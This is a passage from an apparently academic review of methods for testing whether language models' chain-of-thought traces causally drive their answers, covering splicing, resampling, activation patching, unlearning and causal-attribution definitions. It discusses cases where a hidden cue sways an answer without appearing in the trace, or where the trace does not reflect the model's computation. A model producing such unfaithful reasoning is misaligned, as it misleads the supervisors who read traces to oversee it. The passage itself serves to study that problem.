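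Overdetermination and preemption could both occur in a language model. Suppose a model answers B if its total support for B exceeds 3, and the colleague's remark and the rounding trace each add 5. Both support the answer in an ordinary run, but removing either one leaves it unchanged, so the answer is overdetermined. Another model might copy the conclusion of its trace and return to the question only if the trace looks wrong. On an easy problem, its answer comes from the trace, but if an experimenter damages the trace, the model works out the answer from the question. This is preemption, and the experiment itself triggers this backup process.

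The difference matters to anyone who reads traces. In the model with a backup, the answer comes from the trace in every ordinary run. In the overdetermined case, the colleague's remark also influences the answer, and it would still produce B if the trace were sound.

### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what it means for one event to have caused another on a particular occasion, which they call actual causation. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for test but allow it under changed circumstances. Roughly, an event is a cause if three conditions hold:

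- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- There are circumstances, possibly different from the actual ones, in which the outcome depends on the event, and bringing them about doesn't disturb the process that led to the outcome.
- The event contains nothing superfluous.

They illustrate this with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match alone would burn the forest down, the fire would depend on the first match only if the second arsonist hadn't dropped one. If the fire needs both matches, it already depends on each of them. So each match is a cause in both versions.

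*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a stricter test, which allows other variables to be held at their actual values but not changed. Under this test, if two matches are each sufficient to start a fire, the pair is the cause and each match is only part of it.

The two extreme models have the same structure, with the trace and the colleague's remark as the matches. For a run with the cue that ended in B, the definitions classify the trace as follows:

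| Definition | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | a cause | a cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | a cause | part of a cause |

These tests use the same comparisons as the mediation effects. The necessity test keeps the remark, changes the trace, and compares Y(x1, c1) with Y(x1, c0). The sufficiency test removes the remark before changing the trace, and compares Y(x0, c1) with Y(x0, c0). Halpern and Pearl accept a dependence found in either way, so under their definition a backup in the model is rightly no reason to dismiss a trace. But the definition gives the same result for both extreme models, so a supervisor still needs the two effects to know whether repairing the trace would help.

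Preemption requires a more detailed causal model. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's reaches it first. In a model that records only who threw, the two throws are interchangeable. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and consider what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The bottle would not have broken, so Suzy's throw was a cause.

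The frozen-attention experiment by Kang and colleagues is similar. In it, gpt-oss-20b usually followed an edited number only when they fixed its attention to the pattern from unedited runs. If attention can be treated as a variable to hold fixed, as Billy's miss can, the result is evidence that the written number was a cause in ordinary runs, even though changing it alone rarely had an effect.

The definitions do not specify whether a causal model should treat attention that way. Halpern and Pearl state that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions. They consider this an advantage because it focuses debate on which model better describes the situation.

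Researchers also disagree about the definitions. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that causal equations aren't enough and adds a theory of what normally happens. Applying this to a language model would require deciding what counts as a normal run. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues for a general principle about cases of preemption and overdetermination, and concludes that the two main theories in this tradition violate it. Halpern (2015) writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

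For a trace, the missing facts are mostly about the model's internals. In the "either" model, the colleague's remark may have been adding support for B, or it may have been an unused backup. All four potential outcomes are the same in both cases, so splicing cannot distinguish them.

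## Effects of single steps

A model writes its trace one step at a time, and each step becomes part of the input to every later step and to the answer. Each timetable trace has two steps, a duration step that converts 95 minutes to hours and an arrival step that gives the arrival time. In c0 these are "95 minutes is 1 hour 35" and 16:15, and in c1 they are "about an hour and a half" and 16:10. The duration step can change the answer indirectly, by changing the arrival step, or directly, because the model can still read it when it answers.

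### Two routes from one step

With the colleague's remark in the question, the probability of B is 0.40 after c0 and 0.80 after c1. An experimenter can also splice in traces that take one step from each. Suppose, with invented numbers for the two mixed traces, that the results are:

| | Arrival step: 16:15 | Arrival step: 16:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration step: 1 hour 35 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Duration step: about an hour and a half | 0.45 | 0.80 |

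Changing only the duration step adds 0.05, which is its direct effect. Changing only the arrival step to what the model would write after rounding adds 0.15, which is the effect of the rounding through that step. The other 0.20 is interaction, because this model is most likely to answer B when both steps support it.

Pearl (2001) generalised direct and indirect effects to path-specific effects, which pass only along chosen paths. Each arrow on a chosen path transmits the change in the treatment. Every other arrow transmits the value its starting variable would have had without the change. The natural direct effect uses only the direct path from question to answer, and the natural indirect effect uses all the paths through the trace.

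If every step can affect all later steps and the answer, a trace of n steps has 2^n paths from question to answer, so there are four paths with two steps and 1,024 with ten.

### A variable with two values at once

Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how much the remark changes the answer through the duration step's effect on the arrival step. For simplicity, the model always sees the remark when it writes the arrival step and when it answers, and the experimenter varies only whether the model sees it when writing the duration step. To isolate this path, the model must see the rounded duration step when it writes the arrival step but the exact one when it answers.

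Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable a "recanting witness" if it lies on a path that the experimenter wants to include but also has a second path to the outcome that the experimenter wants to exclude. They prove that ordinary experiments can't determine the effect along the included paths when there is such a variable. If no hidden factor affects more than one variable, ordinary experiments can determine the effect in every other case.

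Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. One question is how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, affecting survival both directly and through the antibiotics. As in the Northtown and Southtown example, the missing information is how each patient would respond both with and without the drug. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

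An experimenter can give a language model the rounded duration while it writes the arrival step, then swap in the exact duration before it answers. The same can't be done with a patient, who can't both have pneumonia and not have it. If the model always picks the most probable token, it has exactly one duration step for each version of the question, so splicing identifies the effect as 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

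It partly returns when the model samples its text. Suppose again that the model rounds in 40% of runs without the remark and 75% with it, and that the arrival step always follows from the duration step. The effect then depends on whether the runs that round without the remark are the same runs that round with it, which the two percentages don't determine. There are several ways to pair them:

| Pairing of runs | Average probability of B | Effect through the arrival step alone |
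|---|---|---|
| Model never sees the remark while writing the duration step | 0.56 | none (baseline) |
| Same random number, with low numbers giving rounding in both cases | 0.6125 | 0.0525 |
| Independent draws | 0.5925 | 0.0325 |
| Same random number, with low numbers giving rounding in one case and high numbers in the other | 0.5625 | 0.0025 |

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) offers one way to choose a pairing. Its sampler adds random noise to each token's log-probability, takes the token with the highest total, and reuses the same noise after the input changes. This makes the effect computable, but the effect depends on the sampler, as the probability of necessity does. All pairings would give the same effect if the two steps did not interact, which fits Avin and colleagues' remark that linear models do not have this problem.

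Splicing also produces odd text, such as the trace "95 minutes is 1 hour 35, so 16:10", which contradicts itself. The model may react to the contradiction, as gpt-oss-20b did when two copies of a number differed.

### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the total effect of a sentence, along all paths at once. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solves 25 to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For a sentence S, their method is:

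1. Go back to the point just before S and have the model continue 100 times, each time with a new sentence T in place of S.
2. Have the model continue 100 times from just after S.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which T differs enough in meaning from S, judged by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, D_KL[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)].

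Selecting runs this way depends only on the replacement sentence and not on the text after it, so it avoids the bias that affected the repeated resampling by Macar and colleagues. But it can leave very few runs when the earlier text almost forces the model to write S. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy when few runs remain, for example fewer than ten.

Sentences that set out a plan (15.5% of all sentences) and those that express doubt or backtrack (14.0%) had the most influence on the answer. Calculations (32.7%) and recalled facts (20.1%) were more common but had less influence. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

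The order changed when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, with calculations now shifting the answer most. Forcing an answer cuts off every path through later steps, so a plan can't affect the answer by guiding those steps. Resampling includes those paths, but it gives a low score to a calculation that the model would carry out anyway once it has the plan.

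One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20, and its expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, and expected accuracy rises sharply. It eventually finds that the answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. A test that forces an answer right after sentence 13 misses that sentence's importance, since the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

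Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence changes the chance that a later sentence appears. In another problem, the model has to count how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 89 and writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the chances of five later sentences about checking the count, each by 0.25 to 0.32, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

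One way to isolate direct effects between sentences is to block the model's attention to one sentence and measure how the probabilities of later words change. In one study, the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Both methods could still be accurate, because resampling measures total effects rather than direct ones, but a weak correlation is limited evidence that either is.

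The choice of problems biases the results towards decisive sentences. On a problem that the model always solves, no sentence could score highly, because the answers would be the same with or without it. The method also takes a lot of compute, because an average trace needs about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Removing one unit at a time

A cheaper method is AttriCoT, from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. It divides the question into units x_1 to x_S and the model's output into units y_1 to y_T, which include the answer. A unit can be a sentence or a paragraph. The structural model relates the log-probability of each output unit to the presence of earlier units:

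log P(y_t | earlier text) = Σ_s α_{s,t} I(x_s) + Σ_{τ<t} β_{τ,t} I(y_τ) + γ_t + u_t.

Here I equals 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the experimenter has removed it, γ_t is a constant, and u_t is an error term. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores. In practice, Wei and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, so that long units don't count for more.

AttriCoT removes one unit, runs the remaining text through the model once and measures the log-probabilities of all the later units. Repeating this for all S + T units gives a score for every pair and takes S + T + 1 forward passes, including one for the original text. A trace of 144 units would need roughly 150 passes and no newly generated text, whereas resampling needs thousands of continuations.

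With single removals, the equation for each output unit has as many unknowns as there are different observations, so it always fits perfectly and the data can't show whether the effects of different units are additive. β_{τ,t} is the fall in the log-probability of y_t when y_τ is missing. Since the steps in between stay in place, β measures a direct effect, like the 0.05 in the timetable example. Unlike in an ordinary linear model, multiplying coefficients along a path doesn't give the effect through later steps, because the equation predicts how probable a unit is but takes as input whether it is present.

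Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four open reasoning models and five datasets. For each output unit, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of the total, and recorded how far the output unit's log-probability fell. A good ranking produces a large fall early on. AttriCoT did better than a version of the masking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The lead was 3 to 21% on four datasets, but no more than 4% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse.

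Part of AttriCoT's lead comes from the choice of test. AttriCoT ranks units by how much removing each one lowers the log-probability, so when the test removes one unit, AttriCoT's top unit must produce the largest drop. The masking method instead ranks units by how much the whole distribution over tokens changes. The comparison is more informative when the test removes several units together.

The scores also show that, within a trace, a step's influence on later steps drops quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. The question matters a lot at the start of the output, less for a while, and more again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model goes back to the question to check its answer, but they haven't tested this.

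### Idle steps and redundant steps

Removing a single step from a long trace usually seems to have no effect. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that at most 8.9% of steps were critical in any combination of model and dataset, and none were for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. The share was lower on the harder MATH-500 problems for three of the four models. The paper attributes this to harder problems leading to longer traces, in which each step contributes less.

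A step that seems to do nothing may be idle, or it may be redundant because another step does the same job. Suppose a longer trace for the timetable question contains two separate calculations, one adding 1 hour 35 and the other adding 100 minutes and subtracting 5, along with four remarks about railways. With invented numbers, the probability of the right answer might be:

| Removed from the trace | Probability of C |
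|---|---|
| nothing | 0.95 |
| any one remark | 0.95 |
| the calculation with 1 hour 35 | 0.95 |
| the calculation with 100 minutes | 0.95 |
| all four remarks | 0.95 |
| both calculations | 0.30 |

Each of the six steps scores zero when removed alone, but the whole-trace test shows that the trace raises the probability of C by 0.65. Someone who added up the single-step scores would wrongly conclude that the trace has no effect.

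A Shapley value averages a step's effect over all the orders in which the steps could be added. Here it would be 0.325 for each calculation and zero for each remark. Calculating it exactly requires results for every subset of steps, which means 64 subsets here and about 10^30 for a trace of 100 steps. Wei and colleagues tried a version of AttriCoT that also removes as many random pairs as there are units. With 100 units, it tests 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it has only about a 2% chance of testing the pair that matters. In their experiments, the extra removals improved the test score by about 1% at most.

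Neither resampling nor the pruning method of Yu and colleagues solves this problem. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such overdetermined answers.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also concedes that if a model has several routes to an answer, its steps would look decorative in a removal test even if it reasoned through all of them. In the paper's tests, removing a step mattered in 37% of cases for a MiniMax model, which the paper interprets as a sign of about three overlapping routes. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K was 91%, while *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found no critical steps for the same model and dataset. A gap this large is unlikely to reflect the model's reasoning alone. It probably also depends on what each paper counts as a step and how it obtains an answer after removing one.

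Removing many low-scoring steps together is a better check. In the timetable example, this would delete both calculations and show that they matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* scores each step's causal contribution and runs a test of this kind. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, so many of those steps were either unused or had a substitute in the remaining half. In Kimi-K2.6, the largest model the paper covers, with about a trillion parameters, more than 30% of steps on mathematics problems had scores close to zero.

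A large effect for the whole trace can come from one sentence, many small contributions or several steps that could replace one another. A small effect can result from large effects that cancel out. In the binary-digits problem, the early sentences lowered expected accuracy and sentence 13 raised it again, so comparing accuracy before and after the whole passage would understate the influence of both. A supervisor who can check only part of a long trace can't tell from an average effect which part to read. Scores for each sentence provide that information, but the supervisor may wrongly skip a redundant step that scores low because another step contains the same error.

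## Written text and hidden states as mediators

Experiments that remove or resample a step treat the trace as a string of words, but the model also computes as it reads and writes them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has a list of numbers at each layer, called its hidden state, which the model builds partly from the states of earlier tokens. The hidden state at a word in the trace can therefore contain information about the question that the word itself doesn't convey.

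In the timetable example, c0 and c1 both contain the word "so", but if the question includes the colleague's remark, the hidden state at "so" may already encode that someone favours B.

### How splicing counts this route

Splicing fixes only the words of a trace, and the model recomputes the hidden states. If the remark affects the answer through these states without changing any words, the direct effect measured by splicing includes that influence.

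An experimenter can instead treat the states as the mediator and copy them from one run into another. Write h(x, c) for the hidden states at the positions of trace c when the model has read question x. Suppose the model answers x0, which has no cue, with each of four sets of states in place. The first two probabilities come from the cue example, and the other two are invented:

| States at the trace positions | Words of the trace | Question when the model computed the states | Probability of B |
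|---|---|---|---|
| h(x0, c0) | works out 16:15 | no cue | 0.20 |
| h(x0, c1) | rounds to 16:10 | no cue | 0.30 |
| h(x1, c0) | works out 16:15 | cue for B | 0.34 |
| h(x1, c1) | rounds to 16:10 | cue for B | 0.55 |

With the text as mediator, the natural indirect effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. With the states as mediator, it is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. In the third row, the cue raises the probability of B by 0.14 through the states alone, since the text comes from the run without the cue.

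The thyroid study by Bürger and colleagues estimated the size of this route by comparing the effects when only the words were fixed with those when both the words and the states were fixed. The states carried roughly 8% of the total effect of the thyroxine query and almost none of the effect of the patient's sex.

A trace also gives the model more positions at which to compute, regardless of the text's content. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) cite Pfau and colleagues (2024) for this point in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

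Suppose a model has learned to write forty dots as filler after every question. For a question about an arrival time, it works out the time in its hidden states at those dots and answers C. Replacing these states with those from a question with a different departure time would change the answer, so the states could carry the question's whole effect on the answer, while the text would carry none of it because the dots are the same for every question.

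### Activation patching

Researchers measure effects through hidden states with activation patching, which copies states from one run of a model into another. Yeo and colleagues describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input, and the experimenter stores its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered input that leads to a different answer.
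3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered input again, but the experimenter overwrites the state at one token and layer with the stored one. The later layers continue from there.

Let p be the probability of the original answer. The total effect is p(clean) − p(corrupted), and the indirect effect through the chosen state is p(patched) − p(corrupted). If p(clean) is 0.80, p(corrupted) is 0.20 and p(patched) is 0.50, restoring that state recovers 0.30 of the 0.60 lost.

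As with traces, the choice of baseline affects what patching tests. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, copying corrupted states into a clean run, tests whether the clean states are necessary. Patching a single layer can also miss an effect if the model has already passed the information to later tokens.

### The CoT Mediation Index

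*Bypassing the Rationale* patches all the reasoning positions at once, one layer at a time. It runs the model on a prompt with reasoning text and on one without, then overwrites the states at the reasoning positions in the first run with states from the second. Δcot is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. Control patches do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning text, and Δctrl is their average effect. A rise in log-probability counts as zero. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for a layer is

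CMI = max(0, Δcot − Δctrl) / (Δcot + Δctrl).

The paper sets the index to zero if both falls are tiny, and puts a lower limit on the denominator. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, as do falls of 0.006 and 0.002, while falls of 3 and 3 give zero. The index therefore measures how much the reasoning positions matter relative to other positions, not how much they matter in absolute terms.

The paper tested 11 models on StrategyQA. These are six of them:

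| Model | CMI, averaged over layers | Share of layers with an effect, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

In most models, the effect appears only in a few layers. It is more spread out in Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, which sends each token through a selection of specialised sub-networks. The paper suggests that this design explains the difference, but Phi-mini-MoE-instruct is the only model in the comparison that uses it. Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical results in every column, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

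A more serious problem is that the models didn't write the reasoning text. For StrategyQA, the text consists of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, and the test covers only the first 20 questions. The gap between Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Phi-4 therefore reflects how they use text they were given, and is weak evidence about how training affects their use of reasoning they wrote themselves.

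On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was zero for 17 of 20 answers. The paper interprets this as the model bypassing its reasoning, but those prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, because their only reasoning text was the sentence "Let's think step by step".

On 20 GSM8K problems with worked solutions, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older conversation model, ranged from 0 to 0.87. The paper suggests that harder problems, meaning those whose right answer is less probable without the solution, tend to score higher. However, the second-hardest problem scored 0.

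The control patches are also a poor match. Tokens in the question come before the reasoning, so their states are the same in both runs, and overwriting them changes nothing. And the prompt without reasoning is shorter, so it may have no token at many of the positions to be copied. The paper doesn't explain how it handles these positions.

A low index doesn't establish a bypass either, as the paper acknowledges. The model may read the reasoning at an early layer and store the result at another position. Patching the reasoning positions after that point has no effect.

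### When the answer is fixed in arithmetic

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing positions because its arithmetic questions all have the same format at each level of difficulty. A typical question gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model writes out the steps in a set order, ending with "A = 1 + 5, A = 6".

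They first looked for the answer in the hidden states. For every token and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the value of each variable, which was always a single digit. Across nine models, the best probe before the trace began got A right in 18 to 26% of cases and B, which takes only one addition, in 29 to 67%. During the trace, the best probe for each variable was more than 93% accurate in every model.

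The models therefore don't seem to have a finished answer before they start writing, at least not in a form that a linear probe can detect. In the LessWrong post, by contrast, probes predicted yes-or-no answers before the trace on three of four tasks. Kudo and colleagues suggest that a model can answer those questions from memory, and point out that the post's probes struggled on a logic task where the answer has to be worked out.

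They then patched Qwen2.5-7B with hidden states from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. They counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. Patching the trace often changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. The effect came mostly from the most recent equation that contained the necessary number. For example, the state at "B = 5" influenced the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", which then influenced the 6.

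Kudo and colleagues conclude that the trace is faithful to the answer in this controlled setting. Their experiment shows that the answer depends on what happens at the trace positions, but not whether the words or some further computation matters, because hidden states taken from a problem with different numbers also encode different words. The researchers note that hidden states mix several kinds of information, including features of the input text. The simplest explanation is that the model reads the digits it has just written, but confirming this would require changing the digits in the text.

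The format also makes a direct effect unlikely. The trace copies the relevant equations from the question, and by the time the model reaches "A = 1 + 5, A =", only one small addition remains. A problem whose trace omits some of the numbers in the question would be a harder test.

### Features shared with a direct answer

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that developed CASE) compares the model's hidden state when it answers directly with its hidden state when it answers after a trace. The comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, such as cultural heritage.

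The researchers take the state r at the answer position in the direct run and subtract the contribution of every feature that is active in both runs, which gives r′. Their measure is the fall in the probability of the model's answer ŷ:

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′).

They include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. The table gives Δp averaged over layers:

| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenbookQA | LogiQA | GSM8K |
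|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Removing features that were active only in the direct run usually had much less effect than removing the same number of shared features. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, it lowered the probability by 0.18, compared with 0.92 for shared features. The difference was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.20 compared with 0.37. Removing the most strongly active features, whether shared or not, had about the same effect as removing the shared ones, so shared features may matter mainly because they tend to be strongly active.

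Wang and colleagues accurately describe what they measure as "causal cross-path feature reuse", but this is not mediation by the trace. A model that ignored its trace completely would score high on Δp even though the indirect effect of its trace would be zero. Its state when it answers would be nearly the same with or without the trace, so nearly all its features would be shared, and removing them would greatly lower the probability of its answer.

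Every model has its lowest Δp on GSM8K, where splicing tests generally showed strong reliance on the trace. This may be partly because models assign low probability to their direct answers to these problems, which limits how far that probability can fall. For Qwen3-8B, removing the strongest features lowered the probability by 0.19 in the direct run but by 0.74 after a trace.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein work in the opposite direction, copying features into a direct run to see whether they help. This made the right answer to GSM8K problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The researchers recorded the features at the end of a prompt that included three other worked problems, before the model had written anything. The result therefore concerns the effect of those examples and not of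 a trace for the problem at hand.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek and colleagues intervene on the model's weights. They argue that deleting a step from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it, so the model may simply reconstruct the step. Their procedure is:

1. Have the model write a trace and an answer, and split the trace into sentences.
2. Train the model to make one sentence less probable, while keeping its predictions for sentences from other traces close to what they were.
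3. Ask the altered model the question without a trace.
4. Return to the original weights and repeat this for the next sentence.

A trace counts as faithful if the answer changes for at least one of its sentences. Across four small models and four datasets, 22 to 71% of traces met this criterion. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, the rate was higher than in a version of Lanham and colleagues' mistake test.

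Some of these changes may be side effects. Unlearning one sentence also changed the answers to between 0.5 and 5.2% of other questions from the same dataset, including 3.9% for Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA. Traces have about five sentences, so if each sentence had an independent effect, side effects at the 3.9% rate would change the answer at least once in roughly 18% of traces. The measured rate was 69%, so side effects probably account for only part of it.

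Another problem arises when a sentence states the conclusion, because making that sentence less probable can directly lower the probability of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning such a sentence made the answer it stated less probable.

This method tests whether the knowledge stated in a trace also supports the answer the model gives without a trace. Like Wang and colleagues, Tutek and colleagues use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. When unlearning changed both answers, the new trace supported a different answer than the old trace did in 67 to 94% of cases. This fits the common-cause structure, in which the same stored knowledge shapes both the trace and the answer, and the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

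*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies the unlearning test to traces that don't mention a cue. The test is restricted to cases where the model's answers with and without a trace match, so here the model gives the cued answer even without a trace. Passing the test can show that the trace contains knowledge the answer relies on, but not that the cue's effect depended on the trace.

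### Different quantities under one name

All these methods claim to measure faithfulness, but they change different things, and some don't involve a trace when the model answers.

| Method | What the experimenter changes | Trace present when the model answers? | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | the words of the trace | yes | the answer depends on the text |
| Patching by Kudo and colleagues | states at the trace positions | yes | the answer depends on those states, which also encode the words |
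| CoT Mediation Index | states at the reasoning positions | yes, supplied by the dataset | those positions matter more than random ones |
| Δp | features at the answer position | no, in the main test | the direct answer uses features that are also active after a trace |
| Unlearning | the weights | no | the direct answer uses knowledge that the trace states |

A model can score high in any row but the first even when its text has no effect on the answer. The model with forty dots would show strong effects when patched, and a model that accurately writes out a calculation it has already finished could score high on the last two measures.

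Wang and colleagues compared several measures on Llama-3.1-8B and LogiQA. Δp had a rank correlation of 0.25 with unlearning and about 0.10 with tests that edit the text. They expected weak correlations because the tests measure different properties. If so, a high score on one test can't settle a disagreement about the property another test measures.

### What internal measures can settle

Internal measurements can determine whether an effect passes through the written text or only through the hidden states. The experimenter needs all four sets of hidden states in the table for the timetable example, including the mixed ones, h(x0, c1) and h(x1, c0). The two questions should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. For example, x0 could include a neutral remark with the same number of tokens as the colleague's remark.

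They could also help with overdetermined answers, where splicing can't show whether the remark added support for B or was only an unused backup. Suppose the remark and the rounding trace can each add 5 to the model's total support for B. If researchers could find this total inside the model, they could remove the remark and check whether the total falls from 10 to 5, which would mean the remark had added support, or stays at 5, which would mean it was a backup.

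Such a variable is hard to find. A probe can show that a state contains information without showing that the model uses it. Kudo and colleagues could often read the value of B from the states in the question, but patching those states had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in its trace. Changing a feature isn't conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), cited by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, found that such a change can alter the output for reasons unrelated to the feature's supposed meaning, although other researchers dispute how much this matters.

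Establishing whether a trace accurately describes the model's internal calculation is harder still. Of these methods, unlearning comes closest to testing this, because it checks whether the stated knowledge matters when the model has no text to read. But a model can depend on a fact without using it in the way the trace describes. If a model forgets that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 and then gets the arrival time wrong, it evidently needed that fact or something closely related to it. We can't tell from the error whether the model added the hour first, as in c0, or counted back from 16:20.

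## Reliance on the reasoning and soundness of the reasoning

Anyone can check the arithmetic in trace c0 without access to the model. But this check shows only that the calculation is right, and the model may have chosen 16:15 for some other reason. Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse:

- reliance: with the question fixed, the answer changes when the trace changes
- soundness: the stated steps are true and each follows from what precedes it
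- dependence on meaning: the answer changes when the trace means something different to a reader, and stays the same when only the wording changes

Splicing tests whether the model relies on its reasoning. Soundness depends only on the text and the facts, so it can be checked without an experiment on the model. To test whether the model's answer depends on the meaning of the trace, an experimenter has to compare several versions of the same trace.

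### Four combinations

A trace can be sound or unsound, and the model can rely on it or not. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Combination | Question | Trace | Answer | Answer with another trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, relied on | When does the 14:40 train arrive? | 95 minutes is 1 hour 35, so 16:15 | 16:15 | 16:10 if the trace rounds |
| Unsound, relied on | What does a program return if it puts "hi" in capitals and adds "!"? | The text is still "hi" after the first step | hi! | HI! if the trace has "HI" |
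| Sound, not relied on | Is 4,137 + 2,859 even? | Both are odd, and (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) | yes | yes, even if the trace claims that two odd numbers have an odd sum |
| Unsound, not relied on | What is the capital of Australia? | The capital is always the largest city, which is Sydney | Canberra | Canberra, whatever the trace contains |

Under mediation definitions, the capital-letters trace is faithful even though it is wrong, and the proof about odd numbers is unfaithful even though it is valid. The capital-letters example is adapted from *Breaking the Chain*, and the others are invented.

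This makes sense given what a reader can do with each trace. In the capital-letters example, the reader can correct the answer by finding and fixing the false step. The proof shows that the sum is even however the model reached its answer, so it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But the proof doesn't help a supervisor predict what the model will do next time, because the answer didn't depend on it. In the Canberra example, the reader can at least see that the answer contradicts the trace, a mismatch that Bao and colleagues often found in six-digit addition.

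### Checklists that determine the answer

In ordinary prose, it is often unclear what answer a model should give after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed function, C, turns a structured piece of reasoning into a decision. Every edit then has exactly one right consequence. The main results cover three tasks:

- RiceChem: the model grades a student's chemistry answer with a checklist of six to eight items, and the grade is the number of items it marks true
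- AVeriTeC: the model checks a claim by answering one to seven yes-or-no questions, which determine the verdict
- TabFact: the model checks a statement about a table by writing a query in a small formal language, and the result of the query is the verdict

With x for the input, m for the structured reasoning and y for the decision, the protocol is:

1. The model reads x and writes m and y.
2. The experimenter changes m to m*, which implies the decision C(m*), and leaves x as it was.
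3. The model receives x again, with m* as the start of its own reply, and writes only a new decision, y*.

This is splicing with an edited trace. The score F_ID is the share of cases in which the first decision matches the model's own reasoning, y = C(m). A second score, F_Strong, is the share in which this is true and the second decision also matches the edited reasoning, y* = C(m*). F_ID minus F_Strong is the share in which the first decision matches but the second doesn't.

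Each cell in the table gives F_ID, then F_Strong:

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Falcon-3 3B | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.82 / 0.37 | 0.19 / 0.10 |
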